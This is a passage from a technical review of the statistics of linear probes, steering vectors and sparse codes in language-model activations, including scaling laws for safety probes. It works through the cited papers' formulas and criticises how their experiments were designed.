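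Sur and Candès found that unpenalised coefficients were 1.499 times too large when n = 4,000, p = 800 and κ² = 5. Solving the equations numerically for this example gives the following values.

| λ | α (true value 2.24) | σ | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.35 | 2.12 | 0.845 | 73.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.24 | 1.35 | 0.857 | 73.9% |
| 0.04 | 1.48 | 0.88 | 0.861 | 74.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.854 | 73.8% |
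| very large | near 0 | near 0 | 0.816 | 72.5% |

Increasing the penalty λ shrinks both the signal and the noise. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.04, the noise shrinks by 59% and the signal by 56%, so the overlap rises. Beyond that, the signal shrinks faster and the overlap falls. At very large λ, all scores stay near zero, so every example has equal weight in the fit and the probe becomes a difference of class means. That estimate is optimal for two Gaussian clouds with equal noise variances, but not when a logistic model generates the labels.

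The best λ also depends on what the weights are for. The component along β has the right length at λ = 0.01, while the direction is best at about 0.04. But the direction varies little with λ, and even the worst value in the table lowers accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. The limited data lower it much more, since the true direction would be 79.5% accurate.

The penalty seems to matter more on real activations than in the worked example. Gao and colleagues compared a fixed λ of 1/n with a λ chosen on held-out texts, for six models and six datasets. Tuning λ raised the accuracy at the best layer by 3.1 points on average, and from 69.8% to 77.0% for hate speech in Llama-3.1-8B. In the worked example, 1/n is practically zero and tuning gains half a point. Different sample ratios could explain some of this difference. Unequal variances probably also contribute. Gao and colleagues rescale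 every coordinate to variance 1, but the coordinates remain correlated, so some directions still vary far more than others.

At the same signal strength, a probe trained on few labels would be nearly useless. For a very large λ, the squared overlap is c²/(c² + p/n), where c is the average of Z(2S(κZ) − 1). When κ² = 5, c is 0.63, so with n = 500 and p = 4,096 the overlap is 0.22 and the accuracy is 55%. Probes on large language models often do far better with 500 labels, so either their signals are stronger or the relevant number of dimensions is well below p.

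### What the sample-ratio test can show

Gao and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in 12 settings, using layers 10 and 20 of each model and three datasets (sentiment in film reviews, general factual claims and hate speech). In each setting, they trained probes on six different fractions of the training data, with five random seeds, and compared the measured accuracy with the predicted accuracy. The median Spearman (rank) correlation was 0.86, and the median Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line, was 0.90.

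The appendix shows that the prediction did not come from solving the fixed-point equations. For every training set, Gao and colleagues took these steps:

1. They trained a second classifier and used its scores on examples it had not seen as a stand-in for the unknown true score β·h.
2. They fitted a straight line that predicts the probe's score from this stand-in. Its slope serves as the signal component, and the spread around the line serves as the noise σ.
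3. They put these values into the accuracy formula.

The experiment takes the signal and noise from the trained probe, whereas a theory of learning curves should predict them. No step uses the sample ratio n/p. The experiment therefore tests whether the accuracy formula converts a signal-to-noise ratio into roughly the right accuracy, but not whether the equations give the right signal-to-noise ratio for a given number of labels.

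The correlations are also biased upwards, because for each setting Gao and colleagues report the penalty that maximised the Spearman correlation. These penalties range from 1/3 to 100,000. The correlations seem to be calculated from just six points each, one for each sample size. With six points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Half of the settings reach this, but that doesn't account for choosing the penalty afterwards. The lowest correlation was 0.60, for hate speech in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B.

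A more basic problem is that p is fixed within each setting. Gao and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends largely on n/p and not on the absolute size of n, but when p is fixed, n/p is proportional to n, so their effects cannot be separated. Nearly any quantity that rises with n, such as log n, would also have a high rank correlation with accuracy. Testing the claim requires varying p and checking whether the number of labels needed for a given accuracy changes in proportion.

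### Scaling laws for safety probes

Wu and Wei (2026) provide measurements of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, although their question was practical. A company that monitors its models with probes has to train new probes for every new model, and wants to know in advance how many labels that will take. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The number of labels ranged from 32 to one million.

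Wu and Wei built six datasets because the public ones were unsuitable. A classifier that only counts words already did well on the 14 public datasets they could score this way, and none had enough labels for a long learning curve. The new datasets cover truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Each consists of pairs of texts that differ only in the words that determine the label. A truth pair states a fact once correctly and once with the wrong object. For example, the two texts might differ only in whether a person served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps.

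Wu and Wei compare two probes. The last-token probe is a ridge-penalised logistic regression on one activation, as in the theory. The all-layer probe reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. They measure error as one minus the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so the error is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for perfect separation.

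The first law describes the error with the maximum number of labels, which they treat as a floor. For a model with N billion parameters it is

$$E(N)=A\,N^{-a}.$$

For truth in the Qwen2.5 family, the all-layer probe has A = 0.15 and a = 0.22, so doubling the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. The measured error falls from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The second law describes how the error falls from 0.5 towards the floor as the number of labels n grows:

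$$E(N,n)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B+n\sqrt N}.$$

The constant B must be fitted for each family and task. In this formula the probe covers half the distance to the floor at n = B/√N. When Wu and Wei fitted this halfway point separately for each model, it fell from about 8,200 labels at 0.5 billion parameters to 240 at 72 billion. The decline is uneven, since the 7-billion model needs about twice as many labels as the 3-billion one.

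Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them to the smallest three or more models of a family and predicting the next larger one. At the largest number of labels, 72% of the 72 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. A straight line through the two largest fitted models came within 0.02 in 54% of cases. For whole learning curves, only 47% of the laws' predictions were within 0.02. The laws closely predicted when the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They put the crossover at 9,300 labels, and it occurred at 9,100.

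These quantitative forecasts are a stronger result than the RAPTOR correlations, but the laws are fitted to data, not derived from a model of how probes learn. Their constants also do not always carry over to other models. Laws fitted to the base Qwen2.5 models overestimated the error for the instruction-tuned versions in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average.

### Why do wider models need fewer labels?

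Neither paper compares its results with the other's, but together the results pose a problem for the theory. In the Gaussian model above, the learning curve depends on n and p only through n/p. If the signal and the spectrum stayed the same, a probe on activations nine times as wide would need nine times as many labels.

The activations of Qwen2.5 grow from 896 dimensions in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest, but the half-way point for the last-token probe falls from 1,788 labels to 15. If it grew in proportion to dimension, it would rise to about 16,000. The figure of 15 is an extrapolation, as the smallest training set had 32 labels, but even 32 would be far below 16,000. The all-layer probe has 30 times as many weights in the largest model as in the smallest, while its half-way point falls by a factor of 34.

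Wu and Wei also tried replacing the number of parameters in their second law with the hidden width. The best exponent on the width across all five families was 0.93, and the fit was almost as good as with √N. The measured curves therefore depend roughly on n multiplied by the width, whereas the theory with a fixed signal predicts that they depend on n divided by the width.

One possible repair is that larger models represent the concept more strongly. The measured floors limit how much this can explain. In the two-class Gaussian mixture with equal variances, a difference of class means with overlap q has an error, in Wu and Wei's sense, of

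$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt2\,\|\mu\|\,q\right),\qquad q^2=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+p/n}.$$

With a million labels and at most 8,192 dimensions, q is close to 1, so the error at that point determines ‖μ‖. The formula then predicts the half-way point with no free constants. The table shows these predictions for the last-token probe on truth. The errors in the third column are approximate. For the smallest and largest models, they come from the all-layer probe's error and its reported lead. The middle model's error comes from the size law.

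| Model | Width p | Error at 10⁶ labels | Predicted half-way point | Measured half-way point | Effective dimension that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 0.26 | 1,260 | 1,788 | 1,270 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 0.12 | 1,120 | 99 | 320 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 0.06 | 1,110 | 15 | 110 |

For the smallest model, the prediction is within a factor of 1.5. As models grow, the stronger signal almost exactly offsets the greater width, so the predicted half-way point hardly changes. The prediction therefore no longer rises ninefold, but it still doesn't explain the fall. For the largest model, it is still about 70 times too high.

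The rest must come from the unequal variances. For a difference of class means with noise covariance Σ, the formula for the half-way point keeps its form, but

$$D=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}{v^2}$$

takes the place of p, where v is the noise variance along μ. The signal strength is now ‖μ‖/√v, which the floor still determines. With equal variances D is simply p. The last column of the table shows the value of D that would reproduce the measured half-way point. It would have to fall from about 1,270 to 110.

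D depends on both the spectrum and how the class difference aligns with it. D is small only if the class difference lies along directions whose variance is high compared with most others, so a spectrum dominated by a few directions does not reduce D by itself. If the class difference lies along a low-variance direction, the high-variance directions add noise to the probe and D can even exceed p, as it must in the first row of the table.

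Direct evidence on spectra gives little support to a fall in dimension alone. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) measured the participation ratio, which counts how many coordinates carry most of the squared activation. In the feed-forward layers of an ordinary 2-billion-parameter model, it dropped below 5% of the width by about layer 10, so activations can occupy far fewer dimensions than are available. But *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) trained models of 70 to 250 million parameters with different feed-forward widths. One measure of effective rank grew almost in proportion to the width, and a stricter one grew as the width to the power of 0.4 to 0.6. These experiments concern activations inside feed-forward layers and much smaller models, so they do not rule out a fall in the dimension of the activations that Wu and Wei probed.

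Better alignment is the more plausible explanation, since it explained why pretraining sped up learning in Wei and colleagues' image networks, but for language models this remains a conjecture. Another explanation is possible because the truth dataset's test set contains only types of fact that are missing from its training set. A probe trained on birthplaces and political parties might be tested on marriages, for example. If large models use one direction for truth across all types of fact and small models use several, the probe would need fewer examples on the large ones. In the theory this would look like stronger signal or less noise, although the actual difference is how well the concept generalises.

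Wu and Wei's data could settle much of this. A million labels are more than 100 per coordinate even for the widest model, which is enough to estimate the class means and the within-class covariance accurately. From these one could compute the signal, the spectrum and D for each model size, predict the whole learning curve, and compare it with the measured one. Replacing one quantity at a time with its value in the smallest model would show which one causes the improvement. Repeating the analysis for each type of fact would show whether the types share a direction.

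A simpler control is to give every model the same width. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, compares activations of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with 300-dimensional word vectors. Because probes tend to score higher with more features, Barenholtz also reduces the activations to their first 300 principal components. Doing the same for the Qwen2.5 models would remove the difference in p. If large models still needed fewer labels, width could not be the cause. However, this reduction discards low-variance directions, which may contain part of a concept such as birth year.

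### How quickly the error falls

The theory does better on the shape of a single learning curve. Wu and Wei found that the last-token probe approaches its floor more gradually than their second law allows. They therefore added a steepness g:

$$E(N,n)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\,\frac{B^g}{B^g+(n\sqrt N)^g}.$$

With g = 1, this is the original law. Far beyond the half-way point, the remaining excess error falls like 1/n^g. For truth in Qwen2.5, the fitted g was 0.61.

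The exponent for the Gaussian mixture depends on the number of labels. With very few labels, q and the reduction in error both grow like √n, and with many labels, the excess error falls like 1/n. A curve with one constant g therefore needs a value between 0.5 and 1. At the half-way point, the theoretical curve has the same slope as Wu and Wei's formula with g of about 0.75, for both the smallest and the largest model in the table. The measured value of 0.61 is somewhat lower, but the last-token values across the five families range from 0.54 to 0.79, which includes the theoretical value.

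The steepness of the all-layer probe's curve varies more. On truth it ranges from 0.81 to 1.02 across model families. For Qwen2.5 it is 1.33 on sycophancy, 0.42 on harmful requests and 0.37 on prompt injection. The last two curves are much flatter than the equal-variance curve. On harmful requests, for example, the probe on the 0.5-billion-parameter model needs 600 labels to reach an error of 0.20 and 560,000 to reach 0.10.

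Unequal variances can produce such a long tail. A probe learns the part of a concept along high-variance directions from few labels and needs many more for the rest. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) derives how fast the error decays for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training points, on data whose variances follow a power law. The rate depends on how fast the variances decay and how the target spreads across directions. For smooth enough targets, the rate no longer depends on the target. With noisy labels, the error crosses over from one rate to another.

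Different spectra, alignments and amounts of label noise can produce the same rate, so a fitted exponent is not enough to determine the cause. The estimate also depends on the floor, which Wu and Wei take from the error at a million labels. If a curve is still falling there, the assumed floor is too high and the fitted steepness is too large. Their exponent of 0.61 is not comparable with the rates of 0.1 to 0.2 that Wei and colleagues measured on image networks, because those rates describe the fall in total squared error, not in the excess over a floor.

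## Steering with estimated directions

A steering vector can be good in three senses: a second sample of texts would give nearly the same vector, the vector separates texts with the concept from texts without it, and adding it to activations changes the model's output as intended. Exact formulas cover the first two, but the third also depends on the layers after the edit.

### Ridge probes against mean differences

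Gao and colleagues measured the accuracy and stability of several ways of estimating a direction. To measure stability, they refitted each direction 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the examples each time, and averaged the cosine between pairs of refits. The accuracies below are averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset, and the stabilities are medians over 18. The last method, Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), represents a concept as a distribution over directions and relies on averaging.

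| Method | Accuracy, average layer | Accuracy, best layer | Stability, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe, tuned ridge penalty | 81.9% | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Logistic probe, fixed penalty | 78.3% | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Difference of class means | 74.7% | 82.7% | 0.99 |
| GCS | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0.95 |

Averaged over layers, the tuned probe is 7.15 percentage points more accurate than the mean difference, but its direction is less stable. Much of its advantage in accuracy comes from tuning. At the best layer, the probe with a fixed penalty is only 0.9 points more accurate than the mean difference.

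This seems to contradict the theory. Lelarge and Miolane proved that, for two equally common Gaussian classes with equal noise variances, no method classifies better than the mean difference, even with limited data. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) states that, with unlimited data, the mean difference Δμ points in the best separating direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ, when the within-class covariance Σ is the same in every direction.

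Part of the gap comes from the setup. The ridge probe had a fitted threshold and coordinates rescaled to variance 1, while the mean difference used raw activations and a threshold halfway between the class means. The rescaling alone crudely corrects for the covariance. With a very large penalty, the probe's weight on raw coordinate j is proportional to Δμⱼ/sⱼ², the mean difference in that coordinate divided by its variance.

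### What the stability figures measure

From the logistic fixed-point equations, Gao and colleagues derive a formula for the cosine between two refits,

$$\cos\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2},$$

with α and σ as before. This is the squared overlap q², as in the split-half comparison of mean differences, and it likewise requires independent samples. In the experiment, however, any two refits shared about 80% of their examples. Gao and colleagues do not compare the formula with the measured cosines, and the comparison would have failed.

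For the mean difference, the effect of sharing is easy to calculate. Two averages that share 80% of their examples have errors with a correlation of 0.8, so the expected cosine is

$$0.8+0.2\,q^2 .$$

| Overlap q with the true direction | Cosine, independent samples | Cosine, 80% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A mean difference made entirely of noise would still have a stability of 0.80. The measured median of 0.99 implies about 0.95 on independent samples, which is still high. The lowest value for the mean difference was 0.93, on a dataset of true and false facts in two of the models, which implies only 0.65 on independent samples.

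Stability fell below 0.80 for some logistic probes, and was 0.68 for the same dataset in Gemma-7B with the fixed penalty. It can fall this low because each logistic fit makes its own error on a shared example, so the example does not affect both fits equally. For unpenalised least squares with n examples per fit, the correlation between the errors is 0.8(1 − p/n)/(1 − 0.8p/n), which is 0.67 at n = 2p and goes to zero as n approaches p. Weakly penalised probes should therefore be the least stable, which is consistent with the table. Testing the formula itself would require fitting the probes on disjoint halves of the data.

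### One covariance gives both results

When the noise variances differ, the mean difference can point far away from the best separating direction. Pham and colleagues note that the two stay strongly aligned if the ratio c of the largest to the smallest variance is bounded. The cosine between them is at least 2√c/(1 + c), which is 0.6 for c = 9 but only 0.02 for c = 10,000.

The estimated mean difference can be more stable but less accurate than a probe that divides each of its components by the noise variance in that direction. This happens in an example with 2,048 texts in 4,096 dimensions, where the noise variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in all others. Half the mean difference, μ, has a component of 6 along the noisy direction and 1.41 along one of the quiet ones.

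| | Mean difference | Divided by the variances |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 87% |
| Cosine between refits, 80% shared | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The component of 6 is easy to estimate and dominates the mean difference, which makes the vector stable. But it is small compared with the noise in that direction, so it is a weak predictor of the class. The useful signal is in the low-noise directions, where the estimation error is as large as the signal. The two vectors estimate different targets, and the cosine between those targets is 0.27.

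The example does not show which vector to add to the model. A direction along which the class means are far apart could have a large effect on later layers even if it separates the classes poorly. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions.

### Perfect control of a probe

Gao and colleagues also steered a model with their probe directions and reported a success rate of 1.000 in all eight runs. They counted steering as successful if the probe's own probability for the concept was at least 0.9999, or at most 0.0001 when they steered away from it.

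This result follows from the way they chose the steering strength. Let the probe's score be g = ω·h + b. Adding t times the unit vector ω/‖ω‖ to h raises the score by exactly t‖ω‖. They set

$$t=\frac{g_*-g}{\|\omega\|},$$

where g\* = 9.21 is the score that corresponds to a probability of 0.9999. The new score is then g\*, whatever ω is. A probe trained on coin-flip labels would also have a success rate of 1.000.

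The same formula makes the strength of the edit depend on the ridge penalty. In the worked example for logistic probes, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.2 shortened the weights by a factor of 3.1 and hardly changed the overlap, so steering with the λ = 0.2 probe would add a vector about three times as long in nearly as good a direction. In the actual runs, median strengths ranged from 3.6 to 12.4, and the largest strength was 249.

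The probe's score guarantees little about the text the model produces. In the run that steered towards hate speech, the printed example was not hateful: "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

In a separate evaluation of generated text, Gao and colleagues steered towards a target sentiment on 100 neutral film-review prompts, with three random seeds each. A language model rated the texts from 1 to 10 for strength of the target sentiment and for quality, with the method hidden. Sentiment strength averaged 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with GCS and 2.88 with the tuned ridge probe. The two steering methods had nearly equal quality ratings, at 7.88 and 7.91.

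This is evidence of changed behaviour, but the change is small on a ten-point scale. The averages cover only the 160 of 300 cases where every method gave a valid output. The ridge direction, which steered better here, was more accurate but less stable than the GCS direction, although the two methods may also have used different strengths. The judge did not rate texts steered with the mean difference, so the experiment does not show whether the 7-point lead in probe accuracy helps with steering.

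### Why well-estimated vectors still fail

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each steering vector was the average difference, usually over 250 pairs, between activations after the answer that matches the behaviour and activations after the opposite answer. Braun added the vector at layer 13 and measured how the gap between the model's scores for the two answers changed on 500 other questions.

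The average effect was in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of the questions moved in the opposite direction, depending on the prompt format used to build the vectors. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. The average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference predicted which behaviours steered well, as did the separation of the two classes along the vector, both with significant rank correlations. Braun also found that the vectors for steerable behaviours stabilised with fewer pairs. A single pair's difference was typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

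Braun tests no asymptotic formula, but the overlap formula for means connects several of these findings. Let D be the total noise variance of one pair's difference, divided by the squared length of the true mean difference. If the noise is spread over many directions, then:

- an individual difference is about √(1 + D) times as long as the steering vector;
- its cosine with the steering vector is about 1/√(1 + D);
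- a vector from k pairs has a cosine of about √((1 + D/500)/(1 + D/k)) with the vector from all 500 pairs, if the k pairs are among the 500.

The length ratio, the agreement between differences and the speed of convergence therefore all measure the same quantity. A length ratio of 4 gives D = 15, for which the last formula predicts cosines of 0.95 with 100 pairs and 0.97 with 150. Braun reports that most datasets exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. This agrees with the formula, although thresholds are a weak test of it.

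With D = 15 and 250 pairs, the vector's overlap with the true mean difference is 0.97. For the least steerable behaviours, such vectors still moved about half the questions the wrong way, so collecting more pairs would hardly help. Braun concludes that no single direction represents these behaviours well, but acknowledges that the correlations fit this explanation without proving it.

Changing the prompt format did not help either. Braun built vectors from seven formats, and the cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet vectors from different formats had similar average effects and mostly worked well on the same behaviours. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore steer about equally well, so a low cosine between them does not mean that one is wrong.

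Braun also projected the activations onto directions from logistic regression and from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which estimates Σ⁻¹Δμ. The two classes hardly overlapped along these directions, even for behaviours that steered poorly. But this was expected, because a hyperplane can separate almost any labelling of 1,000 training activations in 4,096 dimensions.

### Choosing a layer by class separation

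Braun's measure of separation is the *discriminability index* d′, the distance between the class means along the steering vector divided by the standard deviation within the classes. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used d′ to choose the layer for steering, and tested five behaviours in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs for each behaviour in each model.

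On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs and achieved a median of 83% of the improvement from the full search. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and achieved 97%. For free text, the result depended on which activations were used to compute the vector.

| Activations used for the vector | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
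| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

These forecasts give a ranking, not the size of an effect. Hundia and colleagues compare them with the full search but not with a fixed middle layer, so some of the forecasts' success may only reflect that many layers work well.

They also tried to predict success for single outputs by checking which side of the midpoint an activation falls on. On multiple-choice questions, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.92 to 1.00 for the three behaviours with d′ between about 5 and 10, and near zero to 0.30 for the two with d′ between 1.7 and 2.5. In free text, the method was unreliable for all kinds of vector.

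Hundia and colleagues do not test an asymptotic formula, but d′ is closely related to one. On new data, it is twice the number inside Φ in the accuracy formula for a mean difference. Both they and Braun instead compute it on the activations that produced the vector, which inflates it. For independent examples with equal noise variances, the training value is

$$d'_{\text{train}}=2\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+p/n}.$$

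With 600 activations in 4,096 dimensions, this is 5.2 even if the classes do not differ. For a general covariance, the value without signal is 2√(P/n), where P = (tr Σ)²/tr Σ² is an effective number of dimensions. If P is 100, the value is 0.8. The bias in the experiments is probably well below 5.2, because some measured values were below 2 and the two activations in a pair share a question, so much of their noise cancels. But P can differ between layers, so the bias could change their ranking. Computing d′ on held-out pairs would remove the bias.

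### A stable vector for the wrong concept

A mean difference also contains everything else that differs between the two sets of texts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a confound in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the training instructions into five topics. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, and another of equal size drew about 90% of its examples from one topic.

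The simplest vector in the comparison was the target concept's mean minus the average of all class means. With the skewed topics, its score on AxBench's 0-to-2 scale fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so when the vector was scaled to length 1, its component orthogonal to that direction had a length of only 0.53. Removing the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

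Xenos and colleagues' own method does not need topic labels. It finds a small set of directions in which the spread of the target concept's activations most exceeds the average spread for the other concepts, then projects the steering vector onto them. On the skewed data, the projected vector scored 0.543, or 88% of its score on balanced data, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.071. The method also beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better on AxBench. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, prompting scored 0.97 and the method scored 0.78.

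The planted topic does not test an asymptotic formula either, but it explains how a reproducible vector can track the wrong concept, as the AfroLlama direction tracked sentence length. If the topics add a shift τ to the mean difference μ, more examples bring the estimate closer to μ + τ, not to μ.

### Steering with more than the means

Pham and colleagues try to use class differences that the means do not capture, such as a larger variance in one class. Their method multiplies the activation by a large random matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, adds a mean difference computed in this larger space, and maps the result back. Without the nonlinear function, the method would reduce to ordinary mean-difference steering.

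The theorem gives a lower bound on the extra signal for unlimited data. The bound is positive only if the difference in variances is large enough compared with the difference in means. It contains an unspecified constant, so it does not predict the size of an improvement, and the experiments do not test an exact formula.

On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-9B, the method suppressed all six tested behaviours, and increased five of them, more strongly than the plain mean difference did. Steering towards accepting correction by humans raised the probability of the matching answer from 0.44 to 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the mean difference.

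The evidence on truthfulness is weaker. In Llama-3-8B, the combined score for true and informative answers rose from 34.9% without steering to 37.1% with a mean-based method and 39.1% with the random projection. In Gemma-2-2B the corresponding scores were 38.5%, 40.6% and 42.2%, but the share of true answers fell from 70% to 62.5% with either method. Judging from the reported rates, the test probably used about 40 questions, so one answer is worth 2.5 points. The published standard deviations of about one point measure variation across random matrices, not across questions.

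Pham and colleagues also compared mean differences with LDA directions of equal length. The LDA directions steered less well in both models they tested, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's results. But this does not show that the true Σ⁻¹Δμ would steer badly. Their standard training set has 256 texts, and Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the sample covariance within the classes is zero along at least 3,330 orthogonal directions. With their penalty of 0.0001, LDA puts nearly all of its weight on these directions. Pham and colleagues also suspect that LDA had too few samples. Estimating Σ from a large set of activations, while keeping the same 256 texts for the means, would show whether LDA steered less well because Σ was poorly estimated or because Σ⁻¹Δμ itself steers less well.

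## Sparse codes when the dictionary is known

A probe or a steering vector concerns one concept at a time, whereas a sparse code describes an activation in terms of all concepts at once. Suppose a network stores m concepts along m known directions, which are the columns of a p × m dictionary W. If z holds the strength of each concept on one text, the activation is

$$y=Wz,$$

and only k of the m strengths are nonzero. We write the activation as y because it takes the place of the labels in a regression, with the strengths as coefficients. If m exceeds p, infinitely many codes fit y exactly, so any method has to use the fact that z is sparse. A sparse autoencoder has the harder task of learning W as well.

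### The threshold for ℓ1 recovery

The standard method is the lasso, which minimises ½‖y − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. When y contains no noise, we can let λ go to zero, and the lasso becomes *ℓ1 minimisation*, which picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that fit y exactly.

For a dictionary with independent Gaussian entries, this switches from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding as p grows. Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, prove that the switch happens when p passes a number D, which is very nearly

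$$D=\min_{\tau\ge0}\left\{k(1+\tau^2)+(m-k)\,\mathbb E\big(|g|-\tau\big)_+^2\right\},$$

where g is standard normal and the subscript + again sets negative values to zero. The formula can only overstate the true threshold, by at most 2√(m/k).

A wrong code z + e fits the activation only if We = 0, and ℓ1 minimisation can return it only if adding e does not increase the sum of absolute values. The directions that avoid an increase form a convex cone, so recovery succeeds if W maps no direction in this cone to zero. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem replaces the smallest length of We, over unit vectors e in the cone, with a simpler quantity close to √p − √D, where D is the statistical dimension of the cone. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* uses Gordon's half of the argument to guarantee recovery when p is far enough above D.

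Convexity implies the converse, that recovery fails below D. Thrampoulidis and colleagues obtain noiseless recovery as a special case of their error formula. Amelunxen and colleagues use a different method to prove both success above D and failure below it, starting from an exact formula for the probability that a randomly rotated cone meets a fixed one.

The expression for D is the average squared distance from a vector of m standard normal numbers to τ times the set of slopes of the ℓ1 norm at z. For an active concept the slope is +1 or −1, so it contributes 1 + τ² on average. For an inactive concept the slope can be anything between −1 and 1, so it contributes only when |g| exceeds τ. A larger τ increases the contribution of the k active concepts and reduces that of the m − k inactive ones.

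With m = 256 and k = 8, the best τ is 1.56. Each active concept then requires about 3.4 dimensions, and the 248 inactive ones together require 9.6, for a total of 37. With a million concepts and k = 100, the best τ is 3.24, each active concept requires 11.5 dimensions, and the inactive ones together require 164.

| Concepts m | Active k | k log(m/k) | ℓ1 threshold | ℓ1 threshold, nonnegative codes |
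|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 28 | 37 | 31 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 921 | 1,311 | about 1,200 |

The last column applies when strengths cannot be negative, as in a sparse autoencoder whose ReLU units output zero for negative inputs. The decoder can then rule out errors that make an inactive concept negative, so only one tail of the normal distribution matters and (g − τ)₊ replaces (|g| − τ)₊.

Rough estimates of how many concepts fit into superposition often use k log(m/k). With a constant factor of one, this formula gives 921 dimensions in the larger example, which is 30% too few. No fixed constant is right in every case, because the correct one rises slowly towards 2 as codes become sparser. It is 1.34 in the smaller example and 1.42 in the larger.

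At the threshold, recovery succeeds about half the time. Gordon's theorem guarantees 99% success from about 1,540 dimensions in the larger example and from 84 in the smaller one, where random fluctuations matter more. Amelunxen and colleagues give a simple bound on the width of the transition, but it is several multiples of √m, which is too loose to be informative for a million concepts. A refined version of their theorem accounts for the narrower transitions of very sparse codes. Their simulations used m = 100 and Gaussian dictionaries, as the theory assumes, and the predicted threshold coincided almost perfectly with the line of 50% success.

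For the dictionary of 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions from the introduction, the formula gives a threshold of about 835 active concepts.

### Crosstalk in a linear readout

A linear readout estimates each concept from a single score. If concept i has direction wᵢ and the readout uses the direction bᵢ, the score is

$$b_i\cdot y=(b_i\cdot w_i)\,z_i+\sum_{j\ne i}z_j\,(b_i\cdot w_j).$$

The sum is *crosstalk*, the response of the readout to other active concepts. Suppose the directions are random unit vectors, each readout uses its concept's own direction, and every active concept has strength 1. Two random directions have an overlap of about 1/√p, with a random sign, so the crosstalk is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation √(k/p).

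In 4,096 dimensions with 835 active concepts, this standard deviation is 0.45. Calling a concept active when its score exceeds ½ would miss about 110 of the 835 and falsely report about 4,300 inactive ones. The linear readout would have a 99% chance of making no mistakes only if about 40 or fewer concepts were active.

ℓ1 minimisation does better because it considers all concepts jointly. One common algorithm reads out every concept, sets small values to zero, subtracts what the remaining concepts explain and repeats the process on the residual. Each round removes crosstalk that the previous estimates account for. A standard sparse autoencoder makes only one pass. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, suggests that this could explain why trained autoencoders fail on new combinations of concepts.

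Even a single nonlinear step can help when concepts are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two concepts in one dimension. If the concepts have opposite directions and nonnegative strengths, the activation is z₁ − z₂, and its sign shows which concept is active unless both are. With a ReLU readout, the unexplained share of the variance goes to zero as the concepts become rarer, whereas a linear readout always leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained.

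### Every combination, or almost every combination

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions a linear readout needs to work for every possible set of k active concepts. The concepts can have any strengths between −1 and 1, and every estimate must be within ε of its true value. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly as k². About k² log m dimensions are enough, and no choice of dictionary and readout directions works with fewer than order (k²/log k) log(m/k). Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout does not change the lower bound.

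The upper bound follows from keeping all overlaps below ε/k, so that k active concepts cannot produce crosstalk above ε. Random directions achieve this when p is of order k² log m/ε².

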